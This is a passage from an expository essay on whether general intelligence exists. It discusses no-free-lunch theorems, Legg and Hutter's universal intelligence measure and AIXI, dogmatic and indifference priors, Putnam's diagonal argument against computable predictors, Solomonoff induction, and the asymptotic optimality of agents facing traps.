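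He also doubts that the guarantee is very relevant to science, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and don't switch between them after every observation.

These objections don't apply to a modest version of Schurz's claim. A person who has no idea how likely the eight cases are can't calculate an average, and might sensibly prefer a learner that never falls far behind the best available method. The modest version doesn't guarantee good predictions, because a blend of bad methods may also be bad.

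Schurz had also challenged the uniform average itself. In a 2017 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he called people who adopt it "strongly biased", because they are certain from the start that the world is irregular. He prefers a prior that is uniform over frequencies. For three afternoons, this prior gives a probability of 1/4 to each possible number of openings, from none to three. The sequence 111 then has probability 1/4, but 110 has only 1/12, because the 1/4 for two openings is split equally among 110, 101 and 011. After two openings, the chance of a third is 3/4, which Laplace's rule also gives. Under the uniform average over sequences, it would still be 1/2.

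Wolpert replies that physics supports the uniform distribution over sequences. Statistical physicists treat every arrangement of the spins (tiny magnets) in a material as equally likely, and thousands of experiments bear out their predictions. Under Schurz's prior, a large collection of spins would be as likely to be 90 percent "up" as 50 percent, which is not what physicists find. This is a good reason not to use Schurz's prior for spins, but it does little to support using Wolpert's distribution for bakers, who tend to keep regular hours. Neither prior suits every case, as Edmonds and Gershenson would expect.

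### Whether past success can justify a bias

The obvious reason to expect regular hours is that expecting them has worked before. Hume objected that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what it is supposed to show.

Suppose a man always expects the opposite of what has happened so far, and is nearly always wrong. When someone points this out, he replies that a method with such a bad record is bound to succeed next time. He defends his rule by applying it, just as the newcomer does with hers.

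Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss a way to avoid the circle, taken from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Hume thought that every inductive inference relies on the same principle, that nature is uniform. Sober replied that every inference relies on some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. The newcomer assumes that shopkeepers keep weekly hours. She believes this because of other towns she has lived in, so she also assumes that towns are alike in this respect. She may have reasons for that too, but they will rest on further assumptions, which makes her justification a regress instead of a circle. Okasha finds the regress less troubling, since nobody has to defend a single claim about all of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, and they conclude that the justification of machine learning leads back to Hume's problem.

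Schurz's approach avoids the circularity at a different step. The mathematical proof of the bound on regret doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so the bound gives a non-circular reason to put more weight on methods that have done well, if one's aim is to stay close to the best method available. This reason supports the newcomer but not the perverse man, because no similar bound holds for someone who puts more weight on methods that have failed. But the bound doesn't guarantee that the newcomer's predictions tomorrow will be any good.

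Edmonds and Gershenson's conclusion doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. They deny that a general intelligence exists, and an agent can learn well in an orderly world, as babies do when they learn to talk, even if no one can prove that the order will last.

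## Measuring intelligence across all computable environments

Learning helps only in environments that have some order to find. One way to measure general intelligence is therefore to average an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to the more orderly ones, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does. By this measure, every agent has some general intelligence, so the question is how high an agent can score rather than whether general intelligence exists.

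### The formula

*Universal Intelligence* starts by informally defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Nobody can explain a goal in words to an arbitrary agent, so the environment sends the agent rewards, much as a trainer gives a dog treats.

If an agent lives for infinitely many rounds, its rewards could add up to infinity. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward in round i by γ^i, where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.95, the agent in effect plans about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter wanted no such limit, because every planning horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. So they allow only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The expected total V(a, e) of agent a in environment e then lies between 0 and 1.

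They also require the environments to be computable, which means a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from the history so far. A town whose baker tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to open is computable, since a program can calculate that he opens with probability 1/2. Many uncomputable environments have no finite description, so no computer could use them to test an agent. Most also have little structure for an agent to learn.

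There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on this principle too. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

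Let K(e) be the Kolmogorov complexity of environment e. Its weight is 2^(−K(e)), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight. The universal intelligence of agent a is the weighted sum

Υ(a) = Σ_e 2^(−K(e)) V(a, e).

No valid program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The score therefore also lies between 0 and 1.

A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. For example, a town could have an intricate system of signs and festivals but pay a stranger the same amount whatever she did.

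Intelligent behaviour does not always succeed. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, until the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by then, say yes and die, while a very dim one might survive by luck. The formula includes this game, but it gives more weight to the simpler game without the gun, where noticing the pattern earns money.

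### From a random agent to AIXI

Legg and Hutter argue that agents need to learn to score well, although the formula has no term for learning. They compare several simple agents to show this.

An agent that acts at random doesn't exploit any patterns, so its score is low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A very basic learner should score higher than both. It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the action with the highest average for the current observation 90 percent of the time and a random action otherwise.

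This learner would miss some very simple patterns. For example, an environment might reward the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic learner doesn't take its previous action into account. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can discover the pattern.

Both learners look only one round ahead, which is a disadvantage in an environment modeled on a playground slide. In round k, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) and climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next round gives 2^(−(k+1)). Climbing and then sliding therefore yields more than five times as much reward as resting for two rounds. A learner that looks only one round ahead still rests, apart from occasional random climbs, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

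Each learner can exploit every pattern that the previous one could, so Legg and Hutter conclude that it scores higher. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. A learner with a longer memory has a larger table to fill, so it may learn more slowly, and learning slowly can greatly reduce its score. In the alternating environment, the reward in round k is 2^(−k), so the rewards after round ten total less than 0.001, out of a possible 0.25. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, warned that lucky early actions in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

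AIXI has the highest possible score, as expected, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the equations that define it. It starts by giving each environment e a prior weight of 2^(−K(e)). After every round, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to what just happened. It then considers every possible course of future events and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

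They were less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain deals with information from the human senses, so a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs.

Legg and Hutter say that Edmonds thinks the no-free-lunch theorems make universal intelligence impossible. They reply that the theorems assume a uniform distribution over environments, which their measure doesn't use. They are right, so the theorems can't be used to show that all agents must have the same score. They concede that some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. Such a limit wouldn't apply to AIXI, which isn't computable.

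The reply doesn't affect the weaker claim that no agent is best in every environment. AIXI has the best weighted average, but other agents can still do better in particular environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where they prove that every policy, however bad, is Pareto optimal. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

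Every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no rival can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. If a rival does better somewhere, the two policies must act differently after some history. The rival then does worse in an environment that replays this history and afterwards gives maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does, and no reward to any other. This environment is computable and needs only finitely many states. An agent that always turns left is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is, and any agent that acts differently from AIXI after the same history will do better than AIXI in some environment.

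### Swapping the weights

AIXI ranks first only under the weights that Legg and Hutter chose, and the choice of weights is itself a bias. The two towns show how much that choice can matter. Each town lasts 100 rounds, and each correct turn now gives a reward of 0.01, so the total reward can't exceed 1. One agent always turns left and another always turns right. A third chooses by coin toss for the first 20 rounds and then keeps to whichever turn is rewarded. On average, it makes 10 correct turns in the first 20 rounds and 80 afterwards, so its expected total is 0.9 in both towns.

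Suppose the left-paying town has complexity 5 and the right-paying town has complexity 7, so their weights are 1/32 and 1/128. On another reference machine, the two complexities might be reversed. The table leaves out all other environments.

| Agent | Total in left-paying town | Total in right-paying town | Score with complexities 5 and 7 | Score with complexities 7 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
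| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.0313 | 0.0078 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0313 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |

The specialists swap ranks when the machine changes, but the learner ranks first on both machines, as one would hope from a measure of general intelligence.

The learner outscores "always left" only while the heavier town has less than nine times the weight of the lighter one. A three-bit difference in complexity makes it eight times as heavy, and a four-bit difference makes it sixteen times as heavy. With complexities of 5 and 9, "always left" scores 0.0313 and the learner scores 0.0299. A faster learner could stay ahead at a larger difference, but any learner that makes mistakes in the heavier town will fall behind if the difference is large enough.

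### A machine that favours chess

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the ranking of agents, but they take some reassurance from a well-known theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. One universal machine can imitate another using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any environment's complexity. The weights can therefore change by at most a constant factor. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple.

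Hibbard showed that the theorem guarantees little. For any given environment, he constructed a universal machine on which that environment almost entirely determines every agent's score.

Suppose the environment is chess. On Hibbard's machine, the one-digit program "1" produces chess, so chess has weight 1/2. A program that begins with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 never halts. Every program for an ordinary machine still works, but only with eleven 0s in front of it, so all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001.

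If Deep Blue's expected total reward at chess is 0.9, its score is at least 0.45. An agent whose expected reward at chess is 0.1 scores less than 0.051, even if it excels at everything else. Yet the new machine adds at most 11 bits to the complexity of any environment, so the constant factor in the theorem can be as large as 2^11, or 2,048. In the example of the two towns, a factor of 16 was enough to rank a specialist first.

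One could try to avoid this bias by giving equal weight to each environment in a finite collection. Hibbard did this for environments with a fixed number of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. If no environment ever returns to an earlier state, as he assumed, every agent has the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

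The reason is the same as for predictions about the baker. Each town where a given turn at a given crossroads gives a reward of 1 has a twin where that turn gives 0. A walker who never returns to the same crossroads can't tell which twin she is in, so she expects a reward of 1/2 from every turn.

Hibbard thinks the physical universe never returns to the same state either, because an irreversible process is always happening somewhere. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. Equal weights remove this resemblance, since a turn that earns a reward at one crossroads is no more likely than any other turn to earn one at the next.

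He concluded that useful weights must allow agents to predict the future from the past. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language, with a minimum and maximum program length. In such environments, small changes in an agent's actions usually have small effects, as in the physical world. The minimum length is meant to stop a few environments from dominating the score. But this proposal favours agents suited to a world like ours.

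### An agent afraid of hell

Hibbard changed the examiner's machine. Leike and Hutter also changed the machine that AIXI uses for its prior. They allowed any universal prior, meaning any prior that gives every computable environment a positive weight. Nearly all the weight can still go to a single environment, as long as the others share the rest.

Leike and Hutter build a dogmatic prior around a dogma, which can be any computable policy, such as "always turn left". They describe an environment that behaves like an ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the dogma. Once the agent deviates, it goes to hell, where every reward is 0 forever. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

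Suppose ε is 0.01. AIXI then assigns the punishing environment 100 times the probability of the ordinary mixture. Both predict the same observations as long as AIXI obeys, so experience can never change this ratio. On a scale where 1 is the maximum possible future reward, disobeying has an expected value below 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. In a town where each left turn earns a reward of 0.2 and each right turn earns 1, it could turn left forever.

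AIXI will follow even a very bad dogma, such as a rule that predicts the baker's hours correctly only one day in three, less often than a coin toss would. The threat fails only if AIXI expects almost no reward from following the dogma, or if it considers only the next reward.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine if it uses a suitable dogmatic prior. They also conclude that an examiner can leave AIXI unchanged and choose a machine on which it scores almost 0 while another agent scores almost 1. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that sends any agent that makes AIXI's first move to hell and all other agents to heaven, where every reward is 1. Their third conclusion is that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost the maximum.

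The two towns were much more forgiving. If AIXI considered only those towns and had their weights the wrong way round, it would make one wrong turn, lose 0.01 and then turn correctly for the other 99 rounds. A bad prior does lasting harm when it keeps the agent from finding out that it is wrong, or when the first mistake can't be undone. (AIXI also explores too little for its own good under less extreme priors.)

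Leike and Hutter's other example is the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first m rounds. The machine uses the first m digits of each program as a secret key, with one digit for each round. If a round's digit is 1, the machine swaps left and right before passing on the agent's action. All keys are equally likely, so turning left leads to the same rewards, with the same probabilities, as turning right, and all policies have the same score. This is a no-free-lunch result within the measure, even though every computable environment has positive weight.

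Hibbard wondered whether a machine could make all agents score nearly the same on Legg and Hutter's measure. He thought this would be difficult because the measure counts each environment only once, through its shortest program. Leike and Hutter avoid this difficulty by counting every program that produces an environment. They consider the two methods equivalent for their purposes, though the weights may differ.

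*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats these two examples and adds a "Gödel prior", which stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural. For instance, even the shortest program on the machine behind the indifference prior is longer than m digits. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to define one through the lengths of the programs that universal machines need to imitate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist.

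Another idea is to accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from a familiar one. This would exclude very complicated dogmas, because the translation program has to contain the dogma. It would do less to exclude "always turn left", because that dogma is very short. The translation in the other direction takes only 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The requirement also just moves the problem to the choice of the familiar machine, as Leike and Hutter point out.

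A participant in the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* defends AIXI by asking whether anyone's actual prior would favour one universe so strongly that it prevented reasonable exploration. This is a fair defence for a designer who knows what she believes, but it doesn't justify a measure that is supposed to be the same for every examiner. Legg and Hutter described universal intelligence as free of subjective criteria in 2007, but Hutter and Leike called it "entirely subjective" in 2015.

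Even if everyone agreed on a machine, no computable policy would attain the highest score. The score is still logically possible, because AIXI attains it. Leike and Hutter also prove that computable policies can come as close to it as one likes. One such policy is a lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first k rounds, with k large enough that later rewards hardly matter, though nobody could build such a table and no general method exists for filling it in.

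### How much a preference for simplicity helps

Choosing a sensible machine does not settle how much better than chance a learner can do when simple problems are more likely than complex ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied this question in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* for problems with two labels, where every learner is wrong half the time on average if all target functions are equally likely.

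They use the Solomonoff prior instead of equal weights, which makes a function more likely if short programs produce its labels. They then prove that some learner is wrong less than half the time on average, provided that there are enough inputs and all but a fixed number of them have known labels.

The proof relies on a single function, which labels every input 1. Its probability stays above some fixed δ however many inputs there are. When every known label is 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest. The other functions that fit the known labels become less probable as the number of inputs grows, so this prediction is likely to be correct. In all other cases, the learner can do at least as well as chance.

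The guaranteed advantage is at most δ/2. If δ is 0.01, the proof shows only that the average error rate can be reduced to about 49.5 percent. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak". It refutes the claim that all learners perform equally well under every reasonable prior, but the guaranteed advantage is too small to show that a learner is useful.

They get a much better result for individual functions that are simple. Their learner picks the simplest function that fits the known labels and uses it to predict the others. For a small share θ of known labels among n inputs, its error rate is at most roughly

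2C / (nθ),

where C is the complexity of the true function in bits. Suppose there are a million inputs, 5 percent of them have known labels, and C is 100. The bound is then 0.4 percent. The full formula contains constants, two of which Lattimore and Hutter estimate at roughly 100 to 500 bits each, and these raise the bound to between 0.8 and 2.4 percent.

The learner also needs varied examples. Suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, in order from 0000 to 1111, and each label is the string's first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight labels, which are all 0, it will probably predict 0 for the other eight and get every one wrong. Choosing the examples at random would almost certainly avoid this. Lattimore and Hutter think that even the best learner is unlikely to do well under the Solomonoff prior without good examples.

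This learner is uncomputable, like AIXI, though ordinary compression programs might help to approximate it.

Lattimore and Hutter call the preference for simplicity a universal bias, because it favours no class of structured problems over another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly claims that a learner with this preference assumes only that there is structure of some type. That is true to the extent that every computable pattern has some weight. But the reference machine determines which patterns have the most weight, and Lattimore and Hutter concede that its influence can be fairly large for small problems. For natural machines, they expect this influence to fade once there are more than about a thousand inputs.

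They deal only with prediction and note that search is more complicated because a search algorithm's choices affect what it sees next. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) addresses search.

### Early tests

Because Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, any practical test needs a substitute for it. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built such a test in 1998, before Legg and Hutter published their measure. In their C-test, a person or machine supplies the missing letter in sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g. The test measures a sequence's complexity with a computable quantity that also takes a program's running time into account. Computing it is slow, because finding the complexity of a sequence with a 15-symbol program meant running over two trillion programs. The C-test also gives the test-taker nothing to explore,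 since the answers don't affect what comes next.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided computing complexities by generating programs at random, one bit at a time, and using each program as an environment. Every extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing, so simple environments turn up more often. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

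For their reference machine, they adapted BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and added a command that produces a random symbol. Because of the halting problem, they discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in any round. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100. A digit at the start of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, and they ran each program both ways, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average.

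They tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for each test of every agent except the last, which needed too much computing time. In episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which scored 0 as intended.
2. Freq, which keeps the average reward for each action and ignores everything it observes.
3. Q(0), a simple form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation and revises the estimate after every reward.
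4. Q(λ), a more general form of Q-learning.
5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and trying out possible futures in it.

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter episodes the other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI did relatively worse because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness's first attempts to fix this failed. MC-AIXI's score rose when it spent more effort on planning, but letting its model look further into the past seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

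Legg and Veness also changed the number of symbols and the order in which the machine gave the reward and the observation. The results were much the same. They took this as some evidence that a fairly simple machine gives sensible results, but acknowledged that they had tried only one machine and minor variations of it.

The evidence is also limited because all the agents except the random one were general learners, not specialists like Deep Blue. Hibbard's construction ranks a specialist first by choosing a machine that favours it, and a comparison among learners can't show how often this would happen on ordinary machines. The environments were often very simple, too. Almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five didn't produce very interesting environments.

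Also in 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with simple Q-learning and found that people did no better. As Legg and Veness describe the work, the environments had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and rewards and punishments moved among the states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it.

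Legg and Veness suspect that the test environments suited algorithms better than people, because their patterns had a simple random structure. A person's experience of solid objects and other people would have been of little use there, so it would be rash to infer that a few lines of code are as generally intelligent as a person. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in the real world. They didn't build one, because it would be far more difficult to develop than their version of BF.

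## Environments in which a given learner must fail

The no-free-lunch theorems and the universal intelligence measure both average over many environments, so their implications depend on how much weight each environment gets. In 1963, Hilary Putnam found a limit on learners that involves no average. He showed how to construct, for any predictor a computer can run, an orderly sequence that the predictor never learns.

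Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic, a formal method for working out how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the argument as a conflict between two demands that no such method can meet together: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable.

### Doing the opposite

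Suppose a newcomer predicts each day whether the baker will open (1) or stay shut (0). She predicts whichever has happened more often so far, or 1 if they are tied. We can construct a sequence she never learns by going through the days in order, working out her prediction for each day from the previous days, and having the baker do the opposite.

| Day | Record so far | Her prediction | What the baker does |
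|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0101 | 1 | 0 |

A learner who predicts that a bakery will do each day what it did the day before will always be wrong if the baker opens every other day. The baker doesn't have to know about the learner or want her to fail, since anyone might decide to open on alternate days.

Her neighbour predicts 0 (closed) on the first day, and after that the opposite of whatever happened the day before. He is right about this baker every day. But a baker who always does the opposite of what the neighbour predicts will open every day, and the majority vote is always right about that baker.

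The construction works for any computable predictor. If a program computes the predictor's forecasts, a slightly longer program can repeatedly compute a forecast, reverse it and add the result to the record, so the sequence is computable too. If the forecasts are probabilities, we choose an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than one half. Someone who forecasts a 50 percent chance every day that a bakery will open is never badly wrong, but she would still forecast 50 percent after it had been shut for ten years.

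A third person could start with the majority vote and switch between the two methods after each mistake. If either method would be right every day from some point on, she makes only finitely many mistakes. For her, the construction gives a baker who repeatedly shuts for two days and then opens for two (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on), and she is wrong about him every day.

Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) uses this kind of switching to prove the result that Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, that for every computable predictor, another computable predictor learns everything the first learns and more. Belot quotes Putnam's conclusion that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

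The predictor fails on a regular pattern that some other predictor gets right from the first day, whereas the failures in the no-free-lunch theorems come from a lack of order.

### The predictor that escapes

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable sequence. It gives shorter programs more weight, much as AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments, and predicts using the weights of the programs that fit the data so far.

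Hutter gives a limit on the predictor's errors. If each day's score is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, the scores add up to no more than the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. A day on which the predictor gave the actual outcome a probability of one half or less scores at least 1. So if a 100-bit program produces the baker's record, there can be at most 100 such days, however long the record is.

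Solomonoff's predictor is not computable. If a program could compute its forecasts, Putnam's construction would give a computable sequence on which the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of one half or less every day. But if that sequence has a program of, say, 1,000 bits, the limit allows at most 1,000 such days, which is a contradiction.

A program can approximate its forecasts through revisions that converge on them, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. Sterkenburg asks what it would mean to use such a method. The newcomer has to stop revising and make a forecast before the baker opens at two o'clock. If a program decides when she stops, her whole procedure is computable, and there is a computable sequence that it never learns. If no program could make that decision, a computer can't carry out the method.

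Giving predictors help doesn't remove the problem. If a predictor could look up the answer to any halting question, the construction would still produce a sequence it fails to predict, and that sequence would be computable with the same help. Sterkenburg notes that the problem returns at every stronger level of such help.

Even Solomonoff's guarantee holds only if the data come from a computable process, which may include randomness. Hutter considers this a very mild restriction because it allows for all of today's valid physical theories. The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Sterkenburg quotes, joked that as far as he knew, nature was not bound by the same computability restrictions as statisticians.

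A similar conflict arises if a learner must assign probabilities to scientific hypotheses and not just to the next symbol. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider languages that include arithmetic, since many hypotheses are mathematical. One framework, published in 1982, gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. A program that computed these probabilities could settle every arithmetical question, including whether any given program halts, which no program can do. Mercier and colleagues looked for a weaker framework whose probabilities are closer to computable. In the most natural one, the probabilities are definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

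### Simple predictors and simple failures

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that the sequences that defeat a predictor need not be complicated. A program can generate such a sequence by running the predictor and reversing each forecast, which takes only a fixed number of bits beyond the predictor's own program. A simple predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is also simple.

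A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore have roughly that complexity itself. Suppose a predictor with a 5,000-bit program could learn every sequence that has a program of 10,000 bits or less. The sequence constructed from it would have a program only slightly longer than 5,000 bits, so the predictor would have to learn that sequence too, but it never does.

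The theorem concerns learning *every* sequence up to some complexity, but a simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For instance, the baker might toss a coin a million times to draw up a rota and repeat it for ever. The shortest program that generates his hours would be about a million bits long, but a short program that looks for repeated blocks would eventually predict them perfectly.

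Legg also described predictors that are only slightly more complex than they have to be. To learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can produce, such a predictor needs to contain h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless output. Each day it runs all the programs side by side until h of them have produced enough symbols, then predicts with one that agrees with the record. The number h serves the same purpose as the hint that would have told the table-filling learner when to stop, and no general method can find it. According to Legg, the extra complexity in a powerful predictor must include information that it could not learn by watching the sequence.

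But he also proved that a single short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches those seen so far. Sequences that require a complex predictor therefore take too long to compute for anyone to produce them in practice.

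Nobody could use the short program for long either, because the number of steps it needs grows too fast. After 10 days it runs 2,047 programs for 2,048 steps each, or about 4 million steps in all. After 100 days it needs about 6 × 10^60 steps. A faster predictor would still fail on the sequence that reverses each of its forecasts. That sequence takes about as long to compute as the forecasts themselves, because reversing a forecast takes almost no time.

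Legg also proved that, beyond a complexity he puts at around 1,000 bits, no one can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity. If such a proof existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find it and print the predictor, but the earlier theorem rules out any short program for such a predictor. Legg infers that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. Edmonds had made a similar point about machines that could pass Turing's test.

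### Counting the failures

Belot asks how common failure is. He calls his results absolute because they don't depend on how likely each sequence is. In the simplest case, the sequence can be any infinite series of 0s and 1s, computable or not, and a predictor succeeds if it is always right from some point on.

If a predictor is right every day from day 101 onwards, its forecasts and the record of the first 100 days determine the rest of the sequence. There are 2^100 possible records, so the predictor is right from day 101 onwards on only 2^100 sequences. The number is also finite for every other starting day, so all the sequences on which the predictor eventually succeeds fit in one endless list. No such list can contain every endless sequence, so in this sense the predictor fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on.

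This standard is strict, since one mistake every thousand years counts as failure. Belot also considers a more lenient standard that lets the predictor keep making mistakes as long as their share of its predictions falls to zero. A predictor that always says "open" then succeeds even if the baker shuts on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The cases where it succeeds no longer fit in a list, because the baker could either open or shut on each of those days.

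To compare the two sets, Belot uses a game in which two players take turns extending the baker's record by as many days as they like. One player wants the predictor to succeed. The other wants it to fail, and she can always win. On each turn, she doubles the record's length with days the predictor gets wrong, so it has then been wrong at least half the time, and its share of mistakes never settles at zero. Mathematicians call a set "meagre" if the player who wants to stay out of it can always win such a game, and they regard its members as extremely rare.

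If the predictor and the sequence must both be computable, the set of sequences on which the predictor succeeds and the set on which it fails are both countable. Belot still finds that failures are far more common, in a technical sense that takes computability into account.

These comparisons are not probabilities. The computable sequences also fit in a list, so they are a tiny part of all sequences, but if every baker's hours follow a computable sequence, the rest don't matter. Belot's results are still a problem for a common reply to the no-free-lunch theorems. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* replies that an intelligence needs to perform well only in "almost all/most" environments. If "most" means that failures are rarer than successes in Belot's sense, no predictor qualifies. The reply must therefore give some environments more weight than others, and it then depends on the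 choice of weights.

### Two doors

If the newcomer makes a wrong forecast, she loses one day and can start afresh the next. An agent's actions can do more lasting damage, because they can lead it into a trap, a state from which it can never recover the reward it could have had.

Suppose a visitor stands in a hallway with two identical doors. The left door leads to a garden, where she earns a reward of 1 every round forever. The right door leads to a cellar and locks behind her, and she never earns anything. In a mirror-image building, the cellar is on the left and the garden is on the right.

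As with the two towns, she can't tell from what she sees which building she is in. If she opens a door, her chance of ending up in the cellar is therefore at least one half in one of the buildings, and if she doesn't choose the door at random, she is certain to end up there in one of them. She could instead stay in the hallway, which is safe in both buildings, but if that earned 0.3 a round, she would earn less than a third of what she could have.

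Putnam's construction applies only to computable predictors, but the problem here arises whether or not the agent is computable. AIXI, which is not computable, would face the same choice with the same lack of information. The two buildings are also simple.

More experience might help a learner if it contained a clue to the danger, but experience can also mislead. *Universal Intelligence* describes a banknote game in which saying "yes" earns ten dollars each time until round 13, when it is fatal. In a hypothetical variant, the man with the notes instead shoots anyone who says "no" in round 13. The first twelve rounds are the same in both versions, so no policy can guarantee survival in both.

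### Catching up in the end

A weaker standard would let an agent make mistakes at first and require only that it eventually learn to act well. Lattimore and Hutter defined two such standards, also in 2011. Let V(h) be the agent's expected reward after history h, and V*(h) the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from that point. Both values give less weight to later rewards and lie between 0 and 1.

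An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap

V*(h) − V(h)

shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the history gets longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the example of a choice between two actions, one of which pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. A learner that chose the worse action only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would meet the weak standard, because those rounds hardly affect the average. It would fail the strong standard, because its expected reward would fall below the best available in each of those rounds.

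Both standards compare the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. In the cellar every policy earns nothing, so the agent does as well as the best one. As Cohen and colleagues remark, "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". An agent can therefore achieve asymptotic optimality even after a trap has removed any chance of reward.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard in all computable environments if there is a limit on how far ahead it looks. The paper leaves open whether any agent could do so without such a limit. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more from exploring.

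Random exploration can miss things. Suppose an agent acts at random with probability 1/t in round t, and a side door is unlocked only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions in those rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Even if the agent runs forever, it may never try the door while it is unlocked.

No computable agent can meet either standard. Putnam's construction can be adapted to a town that always rewards whichever turn, left or right, the agent is less likely to make. If the agent is computable, so is the town. The best policy for this town earns 1 in every round, while the agent can expect only about one half. More generally, Legg argues that his results also apply to computable agents, because an agent has to predict which of its actions will bring rewards.

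### The price of curiosity

Cohen and colleagues proved, roughly, that if chances of destruction keep arising in an environment, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

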